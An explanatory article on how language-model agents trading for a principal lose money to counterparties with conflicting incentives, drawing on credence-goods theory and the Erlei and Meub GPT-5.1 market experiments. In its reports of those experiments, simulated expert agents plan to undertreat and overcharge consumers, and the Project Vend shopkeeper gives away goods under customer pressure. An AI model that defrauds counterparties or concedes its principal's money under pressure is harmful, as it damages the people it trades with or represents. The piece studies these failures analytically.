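# How language-model agents are exploited by counterparties whose incentives conflict with theirs

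## What it means for an agent to be exploited

A language-model agent is a large language model that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as searching, sending messages, making offers and placing orders. Many people already consult AI about money. In a 2025 Lloyds Banking Group survey, cited in *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., 2026), 56% of UK adults had used AI in the previous year to help manage their finances. Some trials have gone further and let agents close deals. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic had agents buy and sell the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the agents made 186 trades, and people then exchanged the goods in person. An agent that trades will sooner or later meet a party that profits by misleading it. Explaining how much it then loses, and why, takes economics as much as computer science.

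### A van and a garage

Suppose a delivery firm tells its agent to get a broken van repaired. The agent finds a garage that charges a flat $300. The mechanic can tell whether the fault is minor or major, but the agent cannot. A quick patch costs the garage $50 and fixes only minor faults, while a full repair costs it $250 and fixes both kinds. If the fault is major, the garage makes $250 by patching the van and only $50 by repairing it properly.

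The firm is the principal, the person or business for whom the agent acts. The garage is the counterparty, the other side of the deal. A counterparty could also be a private individual or another agent. Incentives are misaligned when the counterparty earns more by doing what harms the principal, as the garage does whenever the fault is major. The agent then has a reason to expect that the garage won't repair the van properly, though an honest mechanic still might.

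Agents also differ in what their instructions tell them to pursue. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulate markets in which sellers face much the same temptation as the garage. They vary an objective prompt, an instruction such as "Your only objective is to maximize your own payoff", and leave it blank in one condition. An agent with a blank objective prompt is a default agent. It knows the rules of its task but is not told what to maximise or whom to favour.

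Default agents matter because ordinary requests usually don't state an explicit objective. The firm asked for a working van but said nothing about margins or suspicion, so the agent relies on habits from its training. In *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase of an experiment with an AI shopkeeper in its offices, Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness led the model to do business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The experiment did not isolate that cause, and it remains to be shown whether default agents are more exposed to exploitation than agents with an explicit objective.

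### Three ways to lose

An agent may believe a false claim, as when a mechanic writes that every van gets a full repair and the agent books because of it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) uses the word "credulity" for the tendency to accept claims that the listener cannot check. It adds that words like "lying" and "believing" are metaphors when applied to language models. In one negotiation transcript that Erdogan and colleagues reproduce, a seller with a cost of 22.4 told a buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost, and the buyer's private notes then put the seller's cost "somewhat above 25". They acknowledge that a single transcript cannot prove that the claim caused the estimate.

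An agent may also ignore what the counterparty's incentives imply, even when nobody has told it anything false. The garage posts only its price of $300, and the agent chooses it because a rival charges $500. In Erlei and Meub's markets, sellers also send only prices, so the simulated buyers have no statements to check. These buyers respond to how low the prices are and overlook which service earns the seller the larger margin.

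An agent can also concede under pressure. Even when it understands the facts and the incentives correctly, it can give way because the other side insists, pleads or flatters. During the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend*, customers cajoled the shopkeeping agent over Slack into handing out discount codes, and it gave away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

Real conversations mix these kinds of exploitation. A seller who says that 25 is below cost is making a claim and also applying pressure. Experiments tend to separate the kinds, though researchers sometimes don't report this. A market in which sellers only post prices can test whether a buyer takes their incentives into account, but not whether it believes claims too readily. A bargaining game with free conversation tests both credulity and firmness under pressure. A model that passes one of these tests may well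 fail another, so a finding that agents "resist exploitation" means little unless the reader knows which kind the experiment tested.

### Measuring the loss

Exploitation loss is what the principal would have earned from the best available choice, given the counterparty's true incentives, minus what it actually earned. In the van example, a running van is worth $900 to the firm, and half of all such faults are major. The rival garage charges $500, but only if the van runs afterwards, so it gains nothing by patching a major fault. The firm can also use neither garage and hire a replacement van, which leaves it with $200. Economists call this $200 the firm's outside option, meaning what it earns by not trading.

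| The agent's choice | What the firm earns on average | Shortfall against the best choice |
|---|---|---|
| The $300 garage, which patches every van | $150 | $250 |
| The garage that charges $500 only if the van runs | $400 | $0 |
| Neither garage; a hired replacement | $200 | $200 |

At the $300 garage, half the vans run, so the firm collects $450 on average, pays $300 and keeps $150. Its exploitation loss is $250. By definition, this loss is measured only against what the agent could really have had. An agent that trusted the garage might measure it from the $600 it expected ($900 minus $300), but $600 was not available from a garage with those margins.

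The counterparty's gain is a poor measure of the damage. By patching every van instead of giving each fault the repair it needs, the $300 garage saves $200 on half its jobs, an average of $100 per job. The firm is on average $450 worse off than it would be with honest work at the same price, and most of that loss benefits nobody.

The figures in the table are averages because a single outcome depends partly on luck. Half the vans that the cheap garage patches do run, and on those days the firm clears $600 even though its agent chose the wrong garage. The better garage may fit a new part with a hidden defect, and then the van stands idle and the firm earns nothing. The agent still chose well, and there is no exploitation loss because no one profited at the firm's expense. Experimenters cannot tell from one outcome whether an agent was exploited, so they run many trials. Erlei and Meub ran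 50 markets for each version of their one-shot game, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran 80 negotiations per model under each arrangement of who knew what.

Agents can also lose through plain error. In another transcript from Erdogan and colleagues, a buyer to whom an item was worth 41.4 accepted a price of 55 while recommending rejection in its private explanation. A safeguard in the experiment blocked the trade. The seller had asked for a high price, as sellers do, but the mistake is hard to attribute to the seller because the buyer acted against its own reasoning.

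Exploitation loss is similar to agency loss, a term used by economists who study delegation. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) defines agency loss as the gap between the outcome a principal intends and the one it gets. The paper focuses on agents that hide information from their principal or pursue their own goals. Exploitation loss can occur even when an agent is completely loyal to its principal, because the conflict of interest is with the counterparty.

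*StratFormer* (2026), a paper on games with hidden information, defines the game-theoretic term exploitability as the additional payoff, relative to equilibrium, that an opponent can obtain by countering a strategy in the best possible way. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Exploitability measures the worst case, whereas exploitation loss measures what happened with one actual counterparty. An agent that pays any price a seller names is extremely exploitable, but it may lose nothing if the sellers it meets are fair-minded. Good results in a friendly market are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe in a hostile one. Anthropic makes a similar reservation about Project Deal, where it did not set out to make the marketplace adversarial.

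### Unequal deals that are still worth making

A principal can gain less from a bargain than the other side does and still be better off than without it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give the example of a kilogram of rice that the buyer can get elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller can sell elsewhere for $1.00. These are their reservation prices, the highest price the buyer and the lowest price the seller can accept without loss. Any price in between benefits both. At $1.50, each gains 50 cents. At $1.80, the seller gains 80 cents and the buyer gains 20. Miceli-Barone and colleagues define the seller's advantage as the seller's gain minus the buyer's, which here is 60 cents.

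Whether the buyer who paid $1.80 suffered an exploitation loss depends on what other deal it could have had. If the seller would have come down to $1.50 for a firmer buyer, the loss is 30 cents. If $1.80 was the seller's final price, the loss is zero and the buyer did well to accept. An observer can rarely know how the seller would have responded to a refusal, so bargaining studies usually report how the two sides divided the gain. An uneven division is a reason to look for exploitation but doesn't prove it. In Project Deal, the same buyer bought the same broken bicycle for $65 when a stronger model represented the seller and for $38 when a weaker one did. The second sale was worse for the seller, but it may still have been better than not selling.

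Philosophers use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes harmful exploitation, which leaves the victim worse off, from mutually beneficial exploitation, in which both sides gain but on unfair terms. In an example it takes from John Locke, the captain of a ship in distress has to pay £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. Locke thought the price unjust. But if no other anchor was available, the captain made the best choice he could, and his exploitation loss is zero. The measure covers avoidable losses of money, not whether the terms were fair.

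### The cost of refusing

An agent could avoid every bad repair by refusing every garage. As the table shows, the firm would then end up with the hired van and $200, when a sound deal would have brought $400. The missing $200 is the cost of excessive distrust. The principal bears it just as it would bear an exploitation loss, but it isn't one, because no counterparty has taken the money.

Losses of this kind are easy to overlook because a deal that never happens isn't recorded as a transaction. In the first phase of Project Vend, a customer offered the shopkeeping agent $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. Nothing suggests that it passed up the offer out of distrust, but the shop still missed about $85 in profit, as much as it would lose by giving many discounts on snacks.

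Distrust can also damage a whole market. Rauba and colleagues cite the standard economics example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a defective one expect the worst and will not pay extra for quality. Owners of sound cars then stop selling, which confirms the buyers' low expectations. Good trades disappear even though each buyer's caution is reasonable given what that buyer can see.

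The aim, then, is for an agent to base its trust in a counterparty on that counterparty's incentives. Psychologists use the term "vigilance" for adjusting how far one believes a source according to its motives and reliability, which differs from general suspicion. In the van example, a credulous agent goes to the $300 garage, and a uniformly suspicious one hires a replacement. A vigilant agent picks the $500 garage because its fee depends on the van running. The vigilant agent needs no more knowledge of engines than the others, but it does need to understand correctly who gains from what. *StratFormer* notes that a strategy tuned to exploit one particular opponent can itself become highly exploitable if it misjudges that opponent, and an agent that misjudges its counterparty's motives runs the same risk.

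### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence comes from simulations. In some, language models play all the buyers and sellers in a small market; in others, two models bargain over a price. Other tests measure whether a model discounts advice from a source with something to sell. Because the experimenter sets the true costs and values in a simulation, they can compute the best choice. But those settings also limit what each simulation can show. Miceli-Barone and colleagues always set the buyer's reservation price above the seller's, so every pair can make a worthwhile deal and every refusal counts as a failure. A credulous buyer can lose part of the gain in that setting, but never meets a seller it should turn away. In Erlei and Meub's markets, by contrast, a buyer who stays out earns 1.6 units, and staying out is sometimes correct.

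Fewer trials use real goods. These trials expose agents to persistent customers and improvised tricks that a designed market leaves out, but Anthropic ran both of its trials largely among its own staff, who are not typical shoppers.

The studies also tested models of different ages. Project Vend began with Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025. Erlei and Meub used GPT-5.1, from later that year. Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which are recent as of autumn 2026. The newest models may no longer have a weakness found in the oldest, but only repeating the same test on them can settle whether they do.

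## What a rational buyer would infer from a seller's prices

Car repair is a standard example of a credence good, a service whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, even after the sale. A driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or only oil. The driver learns the truth only if the car still won't start, which means it needed the major repair and got the minor one. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) models such markets and shows how a buyer with no technical knowledge can still work out a good deal from the seller's prices. Erlei and Meub compare their simulated buyers with the model's predictions.

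In the model, the informed seller is called the expert and the uninformed buyer the consumer. The expert can cheat by undertreating (providing less than the consumer needs), overtreating (providing more than the consumer needs), or overcharging (billing for an expensive treatment after providing a cheap one). Undertreatment and overtreatment waste resources, whereas overcharging only moves money from the consumer to the expert.

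### The market in numbers

The numbers come from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), an experiment with 936 students. Erlei and Meub reuse these numbers for language models. Four experts compete for four consumers. Each consumer has a big problem with probability h = 0.5 and otherwise a small one. A solved problem is worth V = 10 to the consumer and an unsolved one is worth nothing. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A consumer who doesn't buy gets 1.6, and in Erlei and Meub's version an expert without customers earns zero.

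Each expert begins by posting a pair of whole-number prices between 1 and 11, such as {3,7}, with the low price for the cheap treatment and the high price for the expensive one. Consumers see every expert's prices, then choose an expert or stay out. The expert diagnoses the problem without error, treats it and sends the bill. By then the consumer can no longer walk away and must pay even if the treatment fails.

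### No rules

Suppose first that the expert may provide either treatment and charge either price. It earns the most by giving the cheap treatment and charging the high price, so it does this whatever the consumer's problem is. Its profit is the high price minus 2.

A consumer who anticipates this expects to pay the high price every time for a cheap treatment that works half the time, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. The expected payoff is 5 minus the high price. Staying out earns 1.6, so entering makes sense only if the high price is at most 3.4, or 3 in whole numbers.

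The low price should not influence the decision, because the expert never charges it. A consumer who took {3,7} at face value would expect to pay 5 and gain 5 on average. The actual average result would be 5 − 7, a loss of 2. If another expert's high price is 3, the consumer could have gained 2 there, so the exploitation loss is 4.

Competition pushes the high price down to 3, where an expert makes 1 on each customer. It stops there because a price of 2 would leave no profit. Consumers then earn 2 each on average and experts 1 each, for a market total of 12, compared with 24 under honest treatment. The shortfall is the same kind of waste as with the patched vans. On average, two consumers lose a repair worth 10, and the expert saves only 4 each time.

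### The markup rule

Under verifiability, the consumer can see which treatment the expert gave, so the expert has to charge that treatment's price. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with an everyday example, the advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The mechanic then can't overcharge, but can still do the wrong job.

The expert prefers the treatment with the higher markup, meaning its price minus its cost. With these costs, the markups are equal when the two prices are exactly 4 apart. If the gap is smaller, the expert always provides the cheap treatment, and the consumer's expected payoff is 5 minus the low price. If the gap is larger, the expert always provides the expensive treatment, and the consumer gets 10 minus the high price. At a gap of exactly 4, the expert earns the same either way and is assumed to provide what the consumer needs, so the consumer pays each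 price half the time.

| Posted prices | Markup on cheap treatment | Markup on expensive treatment | What the expert provides | Consumer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {3,6} | 1 | 0 | Always the cheap treatment | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| {2,7} | 0 | 1 | Always the expensive treatment | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| {3,7} | 1 | 1 | The treatment needed | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| {4,8} | 2 | 2 | The treatment needed | 10 − 6 = 4 |

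A consumer who compares price levels would pick {3,6} over {3,7}, since the cheaper treatment is the same price and the expensive one is lower. That choice costs the consumer 3 units on average, because the discount on the expensive treatment removes the expert's reason to provide it. Even {4,8}, where both prices are higher, is worth twice as much to the consumer as {3,6}.

Experts who want customers must therefore offer equal markups, and competition then drives prices to {3,7}. Consumers earn 5 each, experts earn 1 each, and total earnings reach the maximum of 24. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's original model allows fractional prices, so competition eliminates the markup, which would mean prices of {2,6} with these costs. With whole-number prices, experts keep a profit of 1 because lowering both prices by another 1 would leave them no profit.

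An expert with no rivals would also choose equal markups, because honest treatment creates the most value and a monopolist can keep nearly all of it. If consumers expect the cheap treatment every time, they will pay at most 3 for it, and the expert earns 1. If they expect the expensive treatment every time, they will pay at most 8, and the expert earns 2. But they will accept {6,10} from an expert they expect to treat them correctly, and the expert then earns 4. In this model, high prices reflect the expert's bargaining power and are not evidence of cheating. Consumers can predict how the expert will behave from the gap between the two markups.

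Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that real sellers may already charge equal markups. Many garages set standard completion times for each job and charge a uniform hourly rate, which may amount to a similar margin on every job. In the laboratory, however, students who played sellers under verifiability rarely posted equal markups.

### Liability

Under liability, the expert must solve the consumer's problem but may charge either price. Undertreatment is therefore impossible, and the only remaining risk is overcharging. An expert could overtreat a small problem, but would save 4 in costs by providing the cheap treatment and charging the high price for it.

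The consumer can count on a solution and expects to pay the high price, so the consumer's payoff is 10 minus that price. The expert's cost is 6 for a big problem and 2 for a small one, and the two are equally likely, so the average cost is 4. Competition brings the high price down to 5, where the expert loses 1 on each big problem and gains 3 on each small one, for an average profit of 1.

Consumers again earn 5 each and the market total is again 24, even though every consumer with a small problem receives a false bill. Consumers lose nothing because they expected the overcharge and competition has already lowered the price to offset it. A study that counts only false bills may therefore misjudge how much buyers lose to exploitation.

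### Why 16 rounds of reputation may not help

Repeat business might keep experts honest. Erlei and Meub let the same experts and consumers trade for 16 rounds, and in some markets consumers can recognise experts they have used before. This reputation is private, since each consumer knows only how it was treated.

The standard argument that reputation changes nothing is backward induction. In round 16, the last, there is no future business to protect, so an expert under no rules gives the cheap treatment and charges the high price. Consumers know this and enter only at a high price of 3 or less, however well the expert treated them before. Honesty in round 15 cannot win the expert better terms in round 16, so the expert cheats in round 15 too. The same reasoning applies to round 14, and so on back to round 1. Under verifiability or liability, the market is already fully efficient in a single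 round, so reputation cannot make it more efficient.

Dulleck and colleagues find that this argument can fail when several sellers compete. In the last round, a consumer does equally well with any seller whose high price is 3, so it loses nothing by returning to one that treated it properly in the past. That return visit is worth 1 to the seller. Skimping on a big problem saves the seller 4 immediately, so repeat business can outweigh that saving only while several rounds remain. They therefore find additional equilibria in which some sellers post a high price of 5 in the first nine rounds and consumers correctly expect a good chance of proper treatment.

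Erlei and Meub's markets also have competing, recognisable experts, so their claim that reputation does not change the prediction looks too strong. Universal cheating is still an equilibrium, but the theory also allows some honesty in early rounds. A buyer that pays 5 to a proven expert in round 2 is therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

### What the predictions assume

All these predictions assume that experts care only about their own earnings and that everyone knows it. Some people are honest with customers even when it costs them money, and a buyer who knew how common such people were could reasonably enter at higher prices.

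The buyer must also know the seller's costs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this "obviously a very strong assumption", and the markup rule can fail without it. If the expensive treatment cost 7 instead of 6, a seller posting {3,7} would make 1 on the cheap treatment and nothing on the expensive one. The buyer would get the cheap treatment every time and earn 2 on average when it expected 5. An agent shopping for a van repair seldom knows the garage's costs that precisely, although it may be able to find typical prices for parts and labour.

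Equal markups remove the expert's reason to cheat but don't provide a reason to be honest. The model assumes that an expert with nothing to gain either way will be honest, and that consumers know this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a slight sense of guilt on the expert's part would be enough to justify the assumption. Without the assumption, consumers could believe that experts with equal markups mistreat them anyway, and the market could settle into a different equilibrium.

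Attitudes to risk matter most where there are no rules. At a high price of 3, a consumer has an even chance of gaining 7 or losing 3, for an average of 2. The prediction that everyone enters depends on consumers being risk-neutral and so preferring this gamble to the certain 1.6 they would get by staying out. A firm that could not afford the loss would have good reason to stay out, and doing so would not show that it had misread the expert.

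Two further assumptions of the model are that all consumers are alike and that the expert who makes the diagnosis also does the repair. A van owner who can take a diagnosis to a second garage is in a different position, because they have another way to check the first garage's advice but must pay a second fee.

### What a seller's words can add

So far the experts have communicated only through prices, which they have to honor. A mechanic who also writes "we always do the full repair" is not bound by that statement. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the term "cheap talk" for statements that do not directly affect anyone's payoff. Such statements can still be informative, but how informative depends on what the speaker wants the listener to believe.

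They illustrate this with a company that has two jobs to fill, one demanding and one undemanding. An applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low, and the company thinks each equally likely. If Sally would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she would claim high ability either way, so the company learns nothing from the claim. With the payoffs in the example, its best choice is then to give her the undemanding job. If Sally has high ability, both she and the company are worse off, because she can't prove it just by saying so.

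Most commercial relationships lie between these extremes. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a speaker who wants the listener to believe a somewhat more favourable account than the truth, and showed that in equilibrium the speaker reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in the proof and confirmed that such equilibria exist.

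Suppose a seller knows an item's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The buyer wants to estimate the quality exactly, and the seller wants the estimate to be 1/8 too high. Exact claims cannot work, because the seller would add 1/8 if the buyer believed them and 1/4 if the buyer subtracted 1/8 to compensate. But two vague claims, "below 1/4" and "above 1/4", can both be credible. The buyer responds by estimating the middle of the claimed range, which is 1/8 or 5/8. A seller whose item is exactly at 1/4 wants an estimate of 3/8, which is halfway between the two, so neither claim is better. A seller with a poorer item wants an estimate below 3/8, which is closer to 1/8 than to 5/8, so the truthful claim is better.

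The same calculation puts the dividing line at 1/2 − 2b for any bias b. As the bias grows, the "below" range shrinks and most items fall into one uninformative category. When b reaches 1/4, the range disappears and the seller's statements carry no information. In Sobel and Crawford's model, the listener does better the closer the two sides' interests are, provided both settle on the most informative equilibrium.

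When a seller haggles over a price, its claims about its costs are often completely uninformative, because it wants the buyer to think they are high whatever they really are. The buyer should therefore ignore such claims when they come without evidence. A consumer should also ignore a promise to treat every problem properly from an expert who posts {3,6} under verifiability. The promise doesn't change the markups, so a rational consumer still values the offer at 2.

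Farrell and Rabin add that listeners can always rationally ignore everything a speaker says, since a speaker whom nobody heeds may as well talk nonsense. They find this implausible when the speaker's and listener's interests agree. They argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" That question describes vigilance fairly well. They also note that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory suggests they should.

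### People who believe too much

Laboratory experiments support both the theory's main prediction and Farrell and Rabin's remark. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) gave a sender a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9). The sender sent a message to a receiver, who then picked a whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned 110 points for matching the secret number and less the further off the choice was. The sender earned the most when the choice exceeded the secret number by a set amount, which ranged from 0.5 to 4 across treatments.

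As the theory predicts, messages became less informative and receivers relied on them less as this amount grew. The theory also predicts that messages carry no information when the amount exceeds 2.5, but they still carried some at 4. Senders were more truthful than was in their interest, and receivers followed the messages more than they would in equilibrium. The pattern persisted when senders themselves had only unreliable information, so Cai and Wang doubt that simple deference to experts explains it.

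When senders with the largest bias announced 5, the true number averaged 3.25 and was 1 in about 44% of cases. A receiver who believed the message would choose 5, and so would one who ignored it, because 5 is the average of all the possible numbers. Given the true numbers when senders announced 5, either receiver would earn about 70 points on average, while one who discounted the message and chose 3 would earn about 80.

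Average earnings in the experiment were nonetheless close to the theoretical prediction, partly because trusting receivers sometimes met truthful senders. Trust was more expensive for buyers in a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of the field, describes the experiment. Sellers knew whether an asset was low, medium or high quality and could say anything about it before the buyer made an offer. In theory, buyers should have ignored these claims and no trade should have occurred. Instead, many buyers believed exaggerated claims and often bid more than the asset was worth. Trade increased, which raised the combined earnings of buyers and sellers, but the extra trade came largely from buyers overpaying.

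Participants in that market took turns as buyer and seller, so the buyers who believed these claims had themselves had chances to exaggerate as sellers. In a 31-round session, Cai and Wang found no clear sign that participants learned with practice to communicate less or trust less.

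## One-shot markets between language-model agents

In Dulleck and colleagues' market experiments, people trusted sellers more than theory predicts. Erlei and Meub ran the same market with GPT-5.1 playing every seller, called an expert, and every consumer. In the one-shot version, each market lasts a single round, so experts have no reputation to protect and consumers have no past visits to learn from.

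### Six hundred markets

Erlei and Meub ran the market without rules, under verifiability and under liability. They used the neutral labels Player A for the expert and Player B for the consumer to avoid suggesting doctors or mechanics. In each case, they tested four versions of the objective prompt. One told the agent to maximise its own payoff, another read "You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B", a third read "Your only objective is to maximize the total payoff of yourself and Player B", and the fourth was blank. They ran 50 markets in each of the 12 conditions, for a total of 600.

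Experts also stated which treatment they would give and which price they would charge, so their intentions are known even for markets that no consumer entered. GPT-5.1 answered all the comprehension questions about the game correctly, so its mistakes probably don't come from misunderstanding the rules.

The prices and entry figures below are Erlei and Meub's, and the other columns follow from the prices. "Cheated" means the expert treats the consumer as badly as the rules allow, and "honest" means it provides the treatment the consumer needs and charges for that treatment. The last column shows the probability of honest treatment above which a consumer expects to earn more by entering than the 1.6 it gets by staying out.

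| Rules | Experts' objective | Average prices | Consumers who entered | Payoff if cheated | Payoff if honest | Honesty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | Blank | {5,8} | None | −3 | 3.5 | 71% |
| No rules | Own payoff | {5,7} | None | −2 | 4 | 60% |
| No rules | Fairness | {4,8} | None | −3 | 4 | 66% |
| No rules | Total payoff | {2,6} | Nearly all | −1 | 6 | 37% |
| Verifiability | Blank | {4,7} | All | 1 | 4.5 | 17% |
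| Verifiability | Own payoff | {5,9} | None | 0 | 3 | 53% |
| Verifiability | Fairness | {6,8} | None | −1 | 3 | 65% |
| Verifiability | Total payoff | {2,3} | All | 3 | 7.5 | 0% |
| Liability | Blank | {8,8} | All | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Liability | Own payoff | {8,8} | All | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Liability | Fairness | {6,8} | All | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Liability | Total payoff | {2,6} | All | 4 | 6 | 0% |

Without rules, trade collapsed unless experts were maximising the total payoff. Experts with a blank or own-payoff prompt always intended to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price, so consumers were right to avoid them. Experts told to care about fairness were mostly honest, apart from some overtreatment. Consumers could not tell this from the experts' prices, because a selfish expert could also have posted {4,8}. Staying out was therefore sensible given what these consumers could see, although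 they gave up about 2.4 each by doing so.

Under liability, every consumer entered and was right to do so. Experts usually charged 8, the highest whole-number price at which a consumer still gains by entering. That price leaves the consumer 2 and gives the expert 4 on average, whereas the theory predicts that competition will push the price down to 5. Any expert could have undercut the others by charging 7, but in a single round they behaved more like monopolists than competitors. If every expert in a market charged 8, the consumer had no better option, so its exploitation loss was zero.

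Experts maximising the total payoff set prices so low that they lost money. Under verifiability, they charged 3 for a treatment that cost them 6. The low prices attracted every consumer and produced nearly all the value the market could create, but no real business could keep selling at a loss.

### Entering at {4,7}

The market with default experts under verifiability is the clearest case of consumers overlooking incentives. The average price is 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, with markups of 2 and 1. The expert therefore earns more from the cheap treatment whatever the consumer's problem is. Undertreating a big problem earns the expert only 1 more but leaves the consumer 7 worse off, because the consumer pays 4 for nothing of value instead of 7 for a solution worth 10.

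A consumer who assumes honest treatment expects to pay 4 half the time and 7 half the time, for an average payoff of 4.5. A consumer who compares the markups expects to get the cheap treatment every time. That treatment works half the time, so the expected payoff is 5 − 4 = 1, less than the 1.6 from staying out of the market. Every consumer entered, and undertreatment by these experts was widespread.

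If the experts always undertreat at these prices, each consumer's exploitation loss is 0.6. The four consumers' combined earnings fall from 6.4 to 4, while the experts' rise from 0 to 8. Total income rises from 6.4 to 12 because half the problems now get solved, but the experts' gain is larger than that increase.

Raising the price of the expensive treatment from 7 to 8 would have made the markups equal and, in the standard model, raised these consumers' average payoff from 1 to 4.

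The loss of 0.6 is small enough that the averaging of prices matters. Erlei and Meub report average prices as whole numbers, and each consumer could choose among four experts. If one of the four posted a low price of 3, a consumer who chose that expert would earn 2 on average even if undertreated, so entering would be the right choice. Although the average offer was bad, consumers may have accepted some better ones.

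### Staying out at {5,9}

Under verifiability, experts told to maximise their own payoff posted average prices of {5,9}. Both prices include a markup of 3, which should reassure consumers because the expert earns the same from either treatment. No consumers entered the market, even though they would have earned 3 on average with honest treatment.

This looks like the opposite of the mistake with {4,7}. Consumers accepted an offer whose markups rewarded cheating and refused one whose markups did not. Together, the two cases support Erlei and Meub's conclusion that GPT-5.1 consumers don't follow the logic of markups, since neither general gullibility nor general suspicion can explain both decisions.

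Refusing to enter probably did not cost the consumers anything, however. Erlei and Meub also report widespread fraud by the own-payoff experts under verifiability, despite their equal markups, so the experts departed from the model's prediction as well. An expert at {5,9} who always gives the cheap treatment leaves the consumer with 5 − 5 = 0 on average, which is 1.6 less than the consumer earns by staying out. Entering would have earned them more only if the experts had treated at least 53% of big problems properly.

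Refusing {5,9} was therefore an error for a consumer who accepts the model's assumption about indifferent experts, but not when measured by exploitation loss.

### The same trust for every expert

Erlei and Meub argue that consumers accepted {4,7} because they looked at prices and ignored markups, but refused {5,9} because they distrusted experts who have no financial reason to be honest. The second explanation requires consumers to reason about the same incentives that they overlook in the first.

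One assumption can account for both, namely that consumers gave every expert the same chance of being honest, say 45%, whatever its markups. They would then enter at {4,7}, where a 17% chance is enough to justify entering, and stay out at {5,9}, where they would need 53%. The same belief reproduces the result in all 12 conditions, because consumers entered wherever the required chance was 37% or lower and stayed out wherever it was 53% or higher.

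The fit was made after the fact using rounded prices, so it does not prove that GPT-5.1 reasons this way. Without liability, a simpler rule fits equally well, since consumers entered when the midpoint of the two prices was 5.5 or lower and stayed out when it was 6 or higher. But that rule fails under liability, where they accepted {8,8}. The consumers evidently gave some weight to the market's rules as well as to prices. Neither explanation requires them to compare the two markups.

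In nine of the 12 conditions, GPT-5.1 consumers made the same choice as a rational consumer in the standard model. The exceptions are {4,7} and {5,9} under verifiability and {2,6} without rules. At {2,6}, a consumer who expected experts to act selfishly would have stayed out to avoid an average loss of 1. GPT-5.1 consumers entered and did well, because their experts were trying to maximise the total payoff and mostly treated them honestly.

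The consumers' success at {2,6} nonetheless points to a larger weakness than the one at {4,7}. A selfish expert could post the same prices, give every customer the cheap treatment and charge 6, making a profit of 4 each time. A consumer who entered would lose 1 on average instead of gaining 1.6 by staying out, an exploitation loss of 2.6. No group of experts in the one-shot markets used this strategy.

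### The same prices with an older model

An earlier experiment shows how much the result depends on the model. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used the same market, rules and four objective prompts with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running 40 markets in each condition. Under verifiability, the default experts posted {4,7}, the same prices as GPT-5.1's default experts, but no consumers entered the market.

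Claude consumers entered every market with liability and none without it. Erlei describes them as approaching an expert only when they would gain even if the expert were purely selfish. At {4,7} this policy was correct and saved each consumer 0.6.

Consumers' caution also made them miss some good deals. Under verifiability, Claude experts told to maximise the total payoff posted prices of {4,8}, with equal markups of 2, and intended to treat everyone honestly. A consumer would have earned 4 on average by entering, so each one gave up 2.4 by staying out, four times what caution saved it at {4,7}. Unlike GPT-5.1's refusal at {5,9}, this refusal lost consumers money, because the experts would have treated them properly.

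Erlei suggested from these results that language models might help consumers avoid fraud, while Erlei and Meub, who used GPT-5.1, warned that agents are vulnerable to it. The conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the consumers came from different models and the prompts differed in details such as how they reminded agents of the rules. But the earlier result shows that language-model consumers do not always accept {4,7} when experts have no stated objective.

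Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused both {4,7} and {4,8}, as a uniformly suspicious agent would. A vigilant consumer would have refused {4,7} but, on the standard assumption, accepted {4,8}, so the difference also doesn't make Claude the more vigilant consumer.

### Are default agents especially vulnerable?

Erlei and Meub use the default market under verifiability as their example of consumers exposed to exploitation. The experiment doesn't show that consumers without an explicit objective are more gullible than others, because changing the objective prompt also changed the prices consumers saw. Consumers faced prices of {4,7} in the default market and {5,9} in the own-payoff market, and those in the own-payoff market may have refused the offer only because it was more expensive.

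Erlei and Meub's description also leaves unclear whether GPT-5.1 consumers received an objective line of their own, so the consumers' instructions may not have differed at all. The objective lines that Erlei and Meub quote are addressed to the expert. They call the consumer Player B, and a neighbouring sentence states whether the agent has a legal duty to solve Player B's problem. In the Claude experiment, Erlei put the objective line in the expert's prompt and did not let consumers see it. Erlei and Meub probably did the same.

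If the consumers received no explicit objective, they were default agents in all 12 conditions. The word "default" then distinguishes only one group of experts from another, and the experiment has no consumers with an explicit objective for comparison. If the consumers did receive one, those at {5,9} had both different instructions and different prices from those at {4,7}, so it would be impossible to tell which difference kept them out.

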